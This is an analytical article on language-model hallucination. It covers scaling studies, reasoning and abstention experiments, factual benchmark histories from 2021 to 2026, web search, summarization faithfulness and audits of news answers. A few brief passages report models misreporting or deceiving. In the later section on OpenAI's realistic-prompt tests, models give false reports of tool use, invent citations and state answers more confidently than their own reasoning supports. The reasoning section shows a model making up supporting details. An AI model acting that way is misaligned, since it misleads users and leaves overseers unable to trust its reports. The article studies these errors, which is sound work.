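In a long answer, an early mistake becomes part of the text that the model continues. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) argues that the resulting chain of errors grows faster in larger models.

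The argument starts from a comparison between a model and a larger one, usually from the same family, which Chakrabarti calls the oracle. For each possible next token x, the disagreement between them is:

δ(x) = ln p_M(x) − ln p_O(x)

Here p_M and p_O are the probabilities that the model and the oracle give to the token. Averaged over the tokens that the model might write, the squared disagreement splits exactly into two parts:

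average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the first part squared bias and the second part risk. Suppose the model gives "Boston" and "Chicago" a probability of 50% each, while the oracle gives them 90% and 10%. Then δ is −0.59 for Boston and 1.61 for Chicago. The average is 0.51, so the squared bias is 0.26, the risk is 1.21 and the total is 1.47.

The formula is correct, but it measures disagreement between two models, not falsehood. If both models are certain of the same wrong city, both parts are zero. In Chakrabarti's measurements, both parts shrank as models grew, but risk shrank more slowly, so its share of the total rose from 31% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 49% for one with 14 billion.

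The evidence about actual errors comes from long answers, whose claims were checked by a version of Claude with web search. The table shows the results for Qwen3, a family of open models, on one set of prompts. The middle column is the starting rate multiplied by Chakrabarti's figure for the relative rise. It is approximate because the two numbers come from different statistical fits.

| Parameters | Claims unsupported at the start | At the end (calculated) | Relative rise | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim |
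|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 72% | 14% | 74% | 80% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 57% | 49% | 48% | 68% |
| 4 billion | 27% | 49% | 87% | 39% | 60% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 42% | 97% | 29% | 50% |
| 14 billion | 19% | 34% | 82% | – | – |
| 32 billion | 11% | 28% | 153% | – | – |

The relative rise grows with model size, mostly because its denominator shrinks. The absolute rise is 9 percentage points for the smallest model and between 15 and 23 for the others, with no upward trend among those larger models. At the end of an answer, the largest model makes fewer than half as many unsupported claims as the smallest.

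The last two columns show the same thing. A claim that follows an unsupported one is 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported itself in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the model with 8 billion parameters. But right after an unsupported claim, the larger model's next claim is unsupported 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller one. Some of this link between neighboring claims may come from obscure topics, on which a model can make several errors in a row without one causing the next. When Chakrabarti left out answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong, the ratio for the larger model dropped from 2.85 to 1.71.

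Answers about subjects from real chat logs give the title more support. The share of unsupported claims from the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters rose from 45% at the start of an answer to roughly 85% at the end, not far below the smallest model's 92%. Overall, though, 37% of the larger model's claims were supported, against 17% of the smallest model's. So larger models lose more of their initial advantage over a long answer, but they do not become less reliable than small ones.

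Chakrabarti also intervened while models were writing their answers. When a model and its oracle diverged strongly, a program adjusted the model's probabilities to reduce the risk without changing the bias. This removed 35% to 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. This suggests that many later errors are avoidable, but the program consulted the larger model for each adjustment, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

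The effect of earlier errors on detection may matter more in practice. One common way to catch errors is to sample several continuations and check whether their meanings differ. This signal was about 30% weaker for unsupported claims that followed another one than for the first in a chain, meaning that the continuations differed less after an initial error.

### Longer reasoning

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models without search on three sets of factual questions. In a follow-up, they compared some of the models with reasoning off or nearly off and with a modest amount of reasoning. These are the results on SimpleQA, with the answered-error rate calculated from the other figures.

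| Model | Correct, off → on | Wrong, off → on | Answered-error rate, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20% → 41% | 25% → 15% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15% → 22% | 82% → 41% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% → 22% | 29% → 48% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% → 26% | 38% → 46% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% → 3% | 77% → 30% | 95% → 90% |

GPT-5 improved in every respect with reasoning, which evidently helped it recall facts that it had stored but could not produce immediately. Qwen3-8B gave far fewer wrong answers but no more right ones, so it was only declining to answer more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered more questions, and its answers were about as unreliable as before.

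In the main experiments, reasoning for longer than this barely changed most models' accuracy, and several models gave more wrong answers. As GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300, the share of SimpleQA questions it got wrong rose by more than 15 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b, the increase was 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions where it had previously abstained. In one case, the model first guessed that a researcher had won an award "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and ended up "fairly sure". With longer reasoning, two models did become more accurate on the questions they answered, or at least less often wrong. In both, about nine in ten of the avoided errors on SimpleQA became abstentions rather than correct answers.

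Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with a standard result from information theory. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model contains an amount of information I about the right one, then however long it reasons:

probability of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I + ln 2) / ln m

For a birthday the model has never read, I is zero and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. Pure guessing fails 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose. The formula counts abstentions as failures, so a model can satisfy the bound without saying anything false.

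Search removes the limit because it brings in new information. On questions that require finding obscure web pages, when GPT-5 mini had a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut the share of questions it answered incorrectly from 17% to 8%. Without the tool, almost 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised the share answered incorrectly by more than 10 percentage points.

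These models date from 2025, but the newer programming study also had mixed results. MiniMax-M3, a 2026 reasoning model, treated only 31% of the nonexistent items as real, by far the best result among the large models. But on 28 of 361 requests, including some it could have fulfilled, it reached its output limit without answering.

### Training models to abstain

How often a model abstains has little to do with its size. In the tests by Robertson and colleagues, Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, abstained on 0.6% of questions and the largest Llama 3.1 on 38%. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are nearly the same size, and each recognized the subject in 39% of its responses. But Llama abstained much more, so it described the wrong subject in only 30% of its responses, compared with 59% for Gemma.

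Two small OpenAI models illustrate what abstention can cost. GPT-4.1 mini almost never abstained. It described the right subject in 78% of its responses and the wrong one in 22%. GPT-5 mini abstained half the time, and its figures were 46% and 4%. (The two differ in other ways, so caution may not explain the whole difference.)

As models grow, their willingness to answer could increase faster than their knowledge. Zhou and colleagues reported something like this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), which Chakrabarti cites. They found that larger models avoided fewer questions and answered more of them wrongly. The result is hard to attribute to size alone because the models also differed in post-training, which mainly determines whether a model declines to answer.

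When Zhao and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to answer only when sure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 abstained on more than 80% of questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two models. A less drastic method is to have a model answer 15 times and take the most common response. This lowered the share of questions GPT-5 mini got wrong by about 8 percentage points, and on SimpleQA about three-quarters of the errors it removed became abstentions.

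Such methods make a model more cautious, but it also needs to be cautious about the right questions. The separate component that Terven and colleagues trained had some success at picking out those questions in trivia, but not in another set of questions. None of these studies gave the same abstention training to models of several sizes, so they do not show whether larger models learn to abstain better.

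### Which errors fall with scale

The comparisons between small and large models cover different ranges of size, so only large differences between the rows mean much.

| Kind of error | Increase in parameters | Fall in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims at the start of a long answer (Qwen3) | 53 times | 82% |
| Describing the wrong subject (Llama 3.1) | 51 times | 75% |
| Attempting impossible tasks (code models) | at least 11 times | 62% |
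| Wrong or missing details (Llama 3.1) | 51 times | 48% |
| Unsupported claims right after another one (Qwen3) | 13 times | 38% |
| Using nonexistent software (code models) | at least 11 times | 31% |

Errors fall quickly with model size on topics that the training text covers many times, such as well-known subjects and famous impossibility results. They fall slowly on the details of obscure subjects, where each further gain in accuracy takes several times as many parameters. For facts missing from the training text and things that do not exist, a larger model has nothing more to memorize. Reducing false answers in these cases depends on search or on the model learning when to decline, and developers can improve both without increasing the model's size.

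## Factual benchmarks of released models, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, researchers have put the same factual questions to successive generations of released models. These tests show how often the models were wrong, but they can't isolate the effect of scale, because a new model usually differs from the last in training text, post-training and reasoning as well as size. Scores from different tests shouldn't be plotted on one curve. In early 2026, for example, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of SimpleQA correctly but only 56% of AA-Omniscience.

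### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021, is the best-known evidence that scaling could make models less truthful. Its 817 questions test whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles a lot causes arthritis. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was truthful about 17 percentage points less often than a related model with 125 million.

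The larger models' lower scores came partly from the test's design. Lin and colleagues tried out more than half of the questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it reliably got right, which counted against that model. The scoring also treated irrelevant remarks and "I have no comment" as truthful, and small models produced a lot of both. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with similar wording. But some of the effect was real, because the larger base models had learned popular myths more thoroughly.

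Later models reversed the result, mostly through post-training. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's ratings, gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as the original. According to its GPT-4 technical report (2023), the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but the post-trained model was much better. The base model had probably learned both the myths and the corrections, and post-training changed which it gave.

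High scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA are now weak evidence that a model is truthful. Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that a few simple rules, applied to the answer options without the question, could pick the right one about 80% of the time.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024. It includes only questions that GPT-4 got wrong in at least one of several attempts. The table below shows some of the original results, with the last column calculated from the others.

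| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Answered-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 91% | 1% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 61% | 1% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 43% | 48% | 9% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5% | 20% | 75% | 79% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 37% | 40% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 36% | 35% | 56% |

OpenAI's larger model gave fewer false answers than its smaller one. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave almost twice as many false answers as the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, because Haiku declined three-quarters of the questions. In both pairs, the larger model was more likely to be right when it answered.

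GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described in February 2025 as its largest model yet, got 62.5% right and 37.1% wrong. Like GPT-4o, it hardly ever declined to answer, but it got far more questions right. A year later, in tests by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% right and 28% wrong, again with hardly any abstentions. The fall in false answers from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro therefore came almost entirely from greater knowledge.

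Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, in 2025. They cut the test to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates and fixing or dropping questions with faulty answers. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of these questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1%. The share of questions without a correct answer fell by nearly 40% between the two models, which were released in the same year.

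### PersonQA

PersonQA is OpenAI's internal test of facts about public figures. It attracted attention in April 2025, when OpenAI's new reasoning models did worse on it than the older o1. OpenAI published the figures in the first two columns. The other columns are calculated from those figures, assuming that both are shares of all questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Answered-error rate |
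|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more true ones and more false ones. This fits the figures, as o3 answered 29 more questions in every hundred than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. The result for o4-mini needs another explanation, since it also had fewer right answers than o1. OpenAI pointed to its size, as smaller models store less factual knowledge.

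The rise was not a lasting effect of teaching models to reason. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini, released that August, also reasons before it answers, yet it gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini on SimpleQA. But the company's open models, released within days of it, still did badly on PersonQA. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, got 30% right and 49% wrong.

### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience provides the most useful recent record, because Artificial Analysis runs new models on it as they come out and reports accuracy and guessing separately. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

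A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, tested them on leading models and revised them. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the program changed it to ask about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded questions it couldn't repair and questions about trivial details of a source, such as when a manual was last edited.

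The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A false answer on this test therefore reflects a failure to follow instructions as well as a gap in knowledge. Another language model grades the answers.

### November 2025 to September 2026

A program that declined every question on the test would have a net score of zero. When the test began in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored higher: Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

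The table shows the leaders on the original version at five dates, from the leaderboard that Jackson and colleagues introduced.

| Date | Best net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 5 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | Gemini 3 Pro, 56% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 25% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
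| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 43 | Claude Fable 5, 65% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |

(The March entry for the lowest rate leaves out two Claude models listed at 0%. One of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a rate of 48% at launch, so the zeros are probably missing data.)

In ten months, the share of questions that the most accurate model did not answer correctly fell from 61% to 33%, a halving time of a little under a year. The share of false answers fell less steadily. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 43, so it answered about 24% wrongly. Its predecessor, Fable 5, answered 65% correctly and 22% wrongly, which gave it the same net score.

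Google's models changed more abruptly. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after the test began, with a net score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to accuracy, which was 14 points higher than Grok 4's. Gemini 3 Pro still guessed nearly every time it didn't know the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The March 2026 leaderboard shows a drop of 41 points, from 91% to 50%.

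Small differences across these dates may not be real, because Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its grading model in August. It says the effect on its overall index was small, but AA-Omniscience is only one part of that index.

### December 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 1.1 in October. It removed the saturated questions and the 600 that had been public, revised faulty questions and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% on the old version, and Fable 5.2 had 79% on the new one. Since the new version is harder, the improvement is probably larger than 12 percentage points.

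The wrong answers can be worked out from the published scores. Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, and 79 minus 67 leaves about 12 wrong answers in every 100 questions. It failed to give a correct answer to 21, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (Rounding in the published scores means that it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at the high reasoning setting. The hallucination rate applies to the 42% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it gave between 4 and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. The table compares four models, all at high or maximum reasoning. Its answered-error rates leave out partly correct answers, which Artificial Analysis doesn't report separately.

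| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate | Answered-error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 4.5% | 37% | 11% | 7% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% | 46 |

At its medium setting, Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the current leaderboard. Without its accuracy at that setting, the number of wrong answers can't be calculated exactly, but it can't be much more than 4 per 100 questions. If accuracy is close to the 58% of the high setting, the number is about 2 per 100.

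Fable 5.2 gives 21 more correct answers than Carbon per 100 questions, but also 7 or 8 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore the better choice when the harm from a wrong answer is more than about three times the benefit of a right one. At a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score below zero, while Carbon and Argon would stay above it.

### Small models that decline

Some of the lowest hallucination rates belong to very small models. MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters, had a rate of 1% on the original version of the test. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8% on the current version, the lowest after Google's models. Models this small can't store many facts, and in March 2026 those of about this size answered only 4% to 7% of the questions correctly. If MiniCPM5-1B did no better, it declined to answer more than 90% of the questions.

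Declining to answer takes very little capacity, because a model can be trained to recognize that a question looks specialized without containing any information about the answer. LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking is about as large as MiniCPM5-1B but had a hallucination rate of 97%, so the difference in their rates must come from training.

Scaling up a model also does not automatically make it more cautious. The figures below are for the Qwen3.5 family of open models and are calculated from the March 2026 results of Jackson and colleagues.

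| Parameters | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1% | 36% | 63% |
| 4 billion | 13% | 70% | 18% |
| 27 billion | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 397 billion | 31% | 61% | 8% |

The smallest model gave the fewest false answers. From 4 billion to 397 billion parameters, correct answers rose by 19 points, but only about 8 of those points came from a drop in false answers. The rest came from questions the smaller model had declined or partly answered.

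A very small model can come close to Argon's hallucination rate, but Argon also answers about half of the test correctly.

### Errors in the answer keys

Language benchmarks have faulty answer keys, as ImageNet did. OpenAI had a third person answer a sample of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the questions had a wrong or disputable answer. Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contained errors, including 57% of those in the virology section.

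Harder questions can lead to more errors in a benchmark's answer key, because fewer people can check the answers. Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 questions written by specialists. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published evidence contradicted about 29% of its answers in chemistry and biology. The exam's makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis says they cleaned and refined the set with help from research communities.

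A 3% error rate in the answer key matters a lot when a model gets 4% of the questions wrong, but hardly at all when it gets 61% wrong, as GPT-4o did on SimpleQA. No one has published an error rate for the key of AA-Omniscience 1.1, but Argon's score gives a rough upper limit. Argon attempted about half of the questions and contradicted the key on about 2% of the whole test, which is about 4% of the questions it attempted. The key can therefore have marked a correct answer wrong on at most about 4% of those questions. Some or even most of Argon's recorded errors could be of this kind. The limit is rough because the key may be less accurate on the questions Argon declined, and because Argon's answers would not expose a mistake in the key that Argon had also learned.

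Memorized answers could distort scores in the other direction, but the new version shows no sign of this so far. Across 86 models in October, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average. This gap is a baseline for later models, which may have been trained on the public questions.

### Web search and cited answers

Web search makes models much more accurate when a fact is easy to look up. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38% for the original GPT-4o without it. The questions suit a search engine because their writers had to supply a web page supporting each answer.

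A model still needs some knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question about "MCP", which in software usually means Model Context Protocol. A model that doesn't know this may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve irrelevant pages.

*HalluHard* (2026), by Fan, Delsad and colleagues, tests search on harder material. It starts each conversation with one of 950 questions about court cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, then asks follow-up questions. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge finds each source, reads it (including full papers where it can) and decides whether it supports the claim.

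The best system tested was Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. About 30% of its claims failed the check, compared with about 60% without search. Even with search, the error rate was far higher than SimpleQA would suggest. Search was better at preventing invented sources than at preventing the model from attributing claims to real sources that don't contain them.

The 30% includes claims that are true but not supported by the cited page, so it overstates the rate of factual errors. The conversations are also deliberately difficult, and Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025. Its successors store far more factual knowledge, but that doesn't guarantee that they represent sources more accurately.

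### Faithfulness to supplied documents

A model needs neither memory nor search to summarize a document that the user supplies. Vectara, a search software company, has models summarize articles and uses a detector to find statements that the articles don't support. On its first set, mostly short articles, the best models had error rates of around 1%. After Vectara switched to longer and more varied articles in November 2025, the best rates were about 3%, and several leading reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceeded 10%.

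That ranking is almost the reverse of one based on knowledge. This may be because models that reason at length add inferences and background of their own, which count as unsupported even when they are true. The detector also makes mistakes, which matters at rates this low.

Newer tests use longer documents and stricter scoring. The medical test MLCR-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs, has 60 questions about long, fragmented patient records. An answer passes only if at least two of three judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. The test's scores don't separate omissions from false claims, so they don't measure how common false claims are.

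### More knowledge or more abstention

On AA-Omniscience, the share of wrong answers is the product of two published figures:

Share wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Knowing more reduces the first factor, and abstaining more reduces the second. For three pairs of models on the original version, the table splits the change in wrong answers between the two factors. The split is calculated by changing accuracy first and then the hallucination rate. Reversing the order changes the size of each factor's contribution but not its sign. All figures are rounded and per 100 questions.

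| Models | Wrong before | Effect of knowing more | Effect of guessing more or less | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus → Claude Fable 5.1 | 31 | −15 | +8 | 24 |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.5 | 49 | −13 | +2 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | −14 | −17 | 22 |

Greater knowledge removed a similar number of wrong answers at all three companies. Only Google's models also came to guess less often. Anthropic's guessed more, and their hallucination rate rose from 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus to about 73% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's extra guessing offset about half of the reduction in wrong answers that came from greater knowledge.

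Greater knowledge reduced wrong answers without reducing correct ones. Over the same periods, correct answers rose by 31 per 100 questions at Anthropic and by 16 at each of the other two developers. Abstention usually does reduce correct answers, but the loss can be small. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrong answers fell from 40 to 22 per 100 questions, while correct answers fell by less than one. Gains in knowledge may have offset some of the correct answers lost to abstention, so the real loss could be larger.

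Other examples were less favorable. GPT-5.1 gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 than GPT-5, but also 3 fewer correct ones. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues added a safeguard to Gemini 3 Pro that withheld an answer if two attempts disagreed. It prevented 19 wrong answers but lost 10 correct ones. Such a filter relies only on whether answers agree, whereas training may teach a model to use other signs that it is unsure.

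Gains from abstention have also been easier to lose. GPT-5.2 gave 6 more correct answers per 100 questions than its predecessor, GPT-5.1, but 13 more wrong ones, which undid most of the earlier improvement. Google has so far kept its models cautious. On the new version, Carbon gives 10 more correct answers per 100 than Argon and only 2 or 3 more wrong ones.

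## Factual errors in everyday use, compared with human error

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports the company's pre-release tests of the model. GPT-5-thinking gave wrong answers to 40% of SimpleQA questions when it had to rely on memory. With web browsing turned on, 4.5% of its factual claims were wrong on prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

### Why the rates differ

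Ordinary users ask many easy questions that benchmarks leave out. Many of their messages ask for few or no facts. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues classified only about a quarter of messages as requests for information and about another quarter as requests for help with writing.

Chatbots can also search the web, which closed-book tests forbid. One of OpenAI's tests, FActScore, has models write biographies of notable people. Five models with browsing got between 1.0% and 5.7% of their claims wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without browsing, those five and two others got between 3.7% and 37.7% wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

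However, longer answers have more chances to contain an error. A SimpleQA answer is usually a single name or date, while a chatbot's reply may contain dozens of claims.

User complaints undercount these errors, most of all on unfamiliar subjects, where users usually can't tell a false answer from a true one.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

If 1% of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 claims in a 30-claim answer are right is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so about 26% of such answers contain at least one error. To reduce the share of answers with an error to 1%, the model would have to get only about one claim in 3,000 wrong.

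Errors are rarely independent, though. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get many details wrong at once. In the extreme case, where an answer's 30 claims are either all correct or all wrong, only 1% of answers contain errors, but each of those contains 30. The average is still 0.3 errors per answer, the same as if errors were independent.

The severity of the errors also matters. On the ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5-thinking's answers averaged 7.2 correct claims, or about 7.5 claims in all. At an error rate of 4.5% per claim, about 29% of answers would contain at least one error if errors were independent. OpenAI's figure per answer is only 4.8%, mainly because it counts only answers with a major error, while the 4.5% includes minor ones. Some of the gap may also be due to errors clustering in the same answers.

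### OpenAI's tests on realistic prompts

OpenAI has published more of these measurements than other developers. It gives the models prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, and another model with web access checks the claims in their answers. The August figures below come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The December figures come from the GPT-5.2 system card, as reported by the news site AIgazine. All the figures are for models with browsing.

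| Published | Model | Claims with an error | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| | o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| | GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| | GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5-thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5-thinking appears in both sets of figures. Between August and December, its error rate per claim fell by three-quarters, while its error rate per response rose by half. The test must have changed, perhaps in its prompts or in how the grader divides an answer into claims, so joining the two sets into one curve would be a mistake. Within each set, the newest model did best. GPT-5-thinking had 78% fewer responses with a major error than o3, and GPT-5.2 had about a third fewer than GPT-5.1.

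Browsing roughly halved GPT-5.2's error rate. *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025) quotes Mashable figures that put the rate without browsing at 10.9%, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5. These rates are apparently per response. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also reports an error rate below 1% with browsing on in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events.

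The absolute rates depend heavily on the grader. People who checked a set of claims for the GPT-5 card agreed with the grader on 75% of them, and the 25% disagreement is large next to a 4.5% error rate. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. If that is right, audits that rely on human checkers may also miss errors. Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the same grader judged them all.

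GPT-5.2's error rate also depends heavily on how difficult the task is. On HalluHard, the test of cited answers to hard questions, its hallucination rate was 38.2% with web search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. On ChatGPT prompts, 0.8% of its claims were wrong. HalluHard's stricter standard is unlikely to account for a nearly fifty-fold difference.

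### Harder prompts in 2026

By April 2026, OpenAI's system cards had switched to reporting factual errors on prompts where they are especially likely. Many of these prompts come from conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. The high-stakes prompts are difficult questions about medicine, law and finance.

| 2026 | New model and comparison | Prompts | Reported change |
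|---|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | User-flagged | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, 3% fewer responses with an error |
| May | GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant | High-stakes | 52.5% fewer false claims |
| | | User-flagged | 37.3% fewer false claims |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | Slightly fewer errors |
| August | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 Instant | User-flagged, high-stakes and fact-heavy | Error rates roughly 60% lower |
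| September | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | Substantially fewer errors |

The May figures come from Claimer's *Public evidence library*, which quotes OpenAI. The others come from four OpenAI publications from 2026: *GPT-5.5 System Card*, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, *GPT-5.6* (for the August update) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card*. OpenAI does not specify in its written descriptions of these tests whether the models could browse.

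In the April result, GPT-5.5's claims were more reliable than GPT-5.4's, but it made more of them per response, which offset most of the improvement when errors are counted per response. If the 23% means that a claim was 23% less likely to be wrong, about a quarter more claims per response would be enough to explain the result.

OpenAI warns that error rates on prompts chosen because older models failed on them are much higher than in ordinary use. Such prompts may also overstate the improvement, because a new model may fail on different ones. A fresh sample of ordinary conversations would be a fairer test.

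In July, OpenAI approximated everyday use by having GPT-5.6 Sol write new final responses to past ChatGPT conversations, then labeling the results automatically. The company described the rate of fabricated facts as "very low" but cautioned that its labels for this category were less precise. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its uncertainty in 10% fewer cases than GPT-5.5.

In December 2025, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of cases in live traffic, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deceptive cases include invented facts and citations, and final answers that were more confident than the model's reasoning. They also include false reports about using tools and leave out honest mistakes, so the figure isn't a factual error rate.

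OpenAI found that larger models in the GPT-5.6 family tended to make fewer factual errors than smaller ones. In August, the smaller Luna cut error rates by about 30% on user-flagged and fact-heavy prompts, half Sol's reduction, but matched Sol on high-stakes prompts.

Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published comparable rates for ordinary conversations. Anthropic's factual tests are mostly benchmarks. On one of them, 100Q-Hard, whose questions were chosen to be difficult, Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% correctly and was unsure on 12.9%, according to hugobowne in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. That leaves about 27% wrong.

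### Audits of news answers

In a BBC study published in February 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered 100 questions about the news, with instructions to use BBC sources where possible. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong dates or numbers.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then organized a larger study of the same four assistants. It involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages, according to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, and their journalists reviewed them. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* lists the main results:

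| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problems | 31% |
| Major accuracy problems | 20% |

The 20% figure is the closest of these to a rate of confident factual error, but it includes outdated information. Gemini raised the 45% figure substantially, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing (EBU, 2025). If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three had significant issues in about 35% of theirs on average.

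The reviewers worked for the organizations whose reporting the assistants were supposed to use, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they were also well placed to spot distortions of that reporting. Their accuracy figure is close to OpenAI's own. OpenAI's grader found major errors in 20.6% of responses from GPT-4o, ChatGPT's standard model at the time. The questions and methods differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but it doesn't suggest that OpenAI's automatic test was far too lenient.

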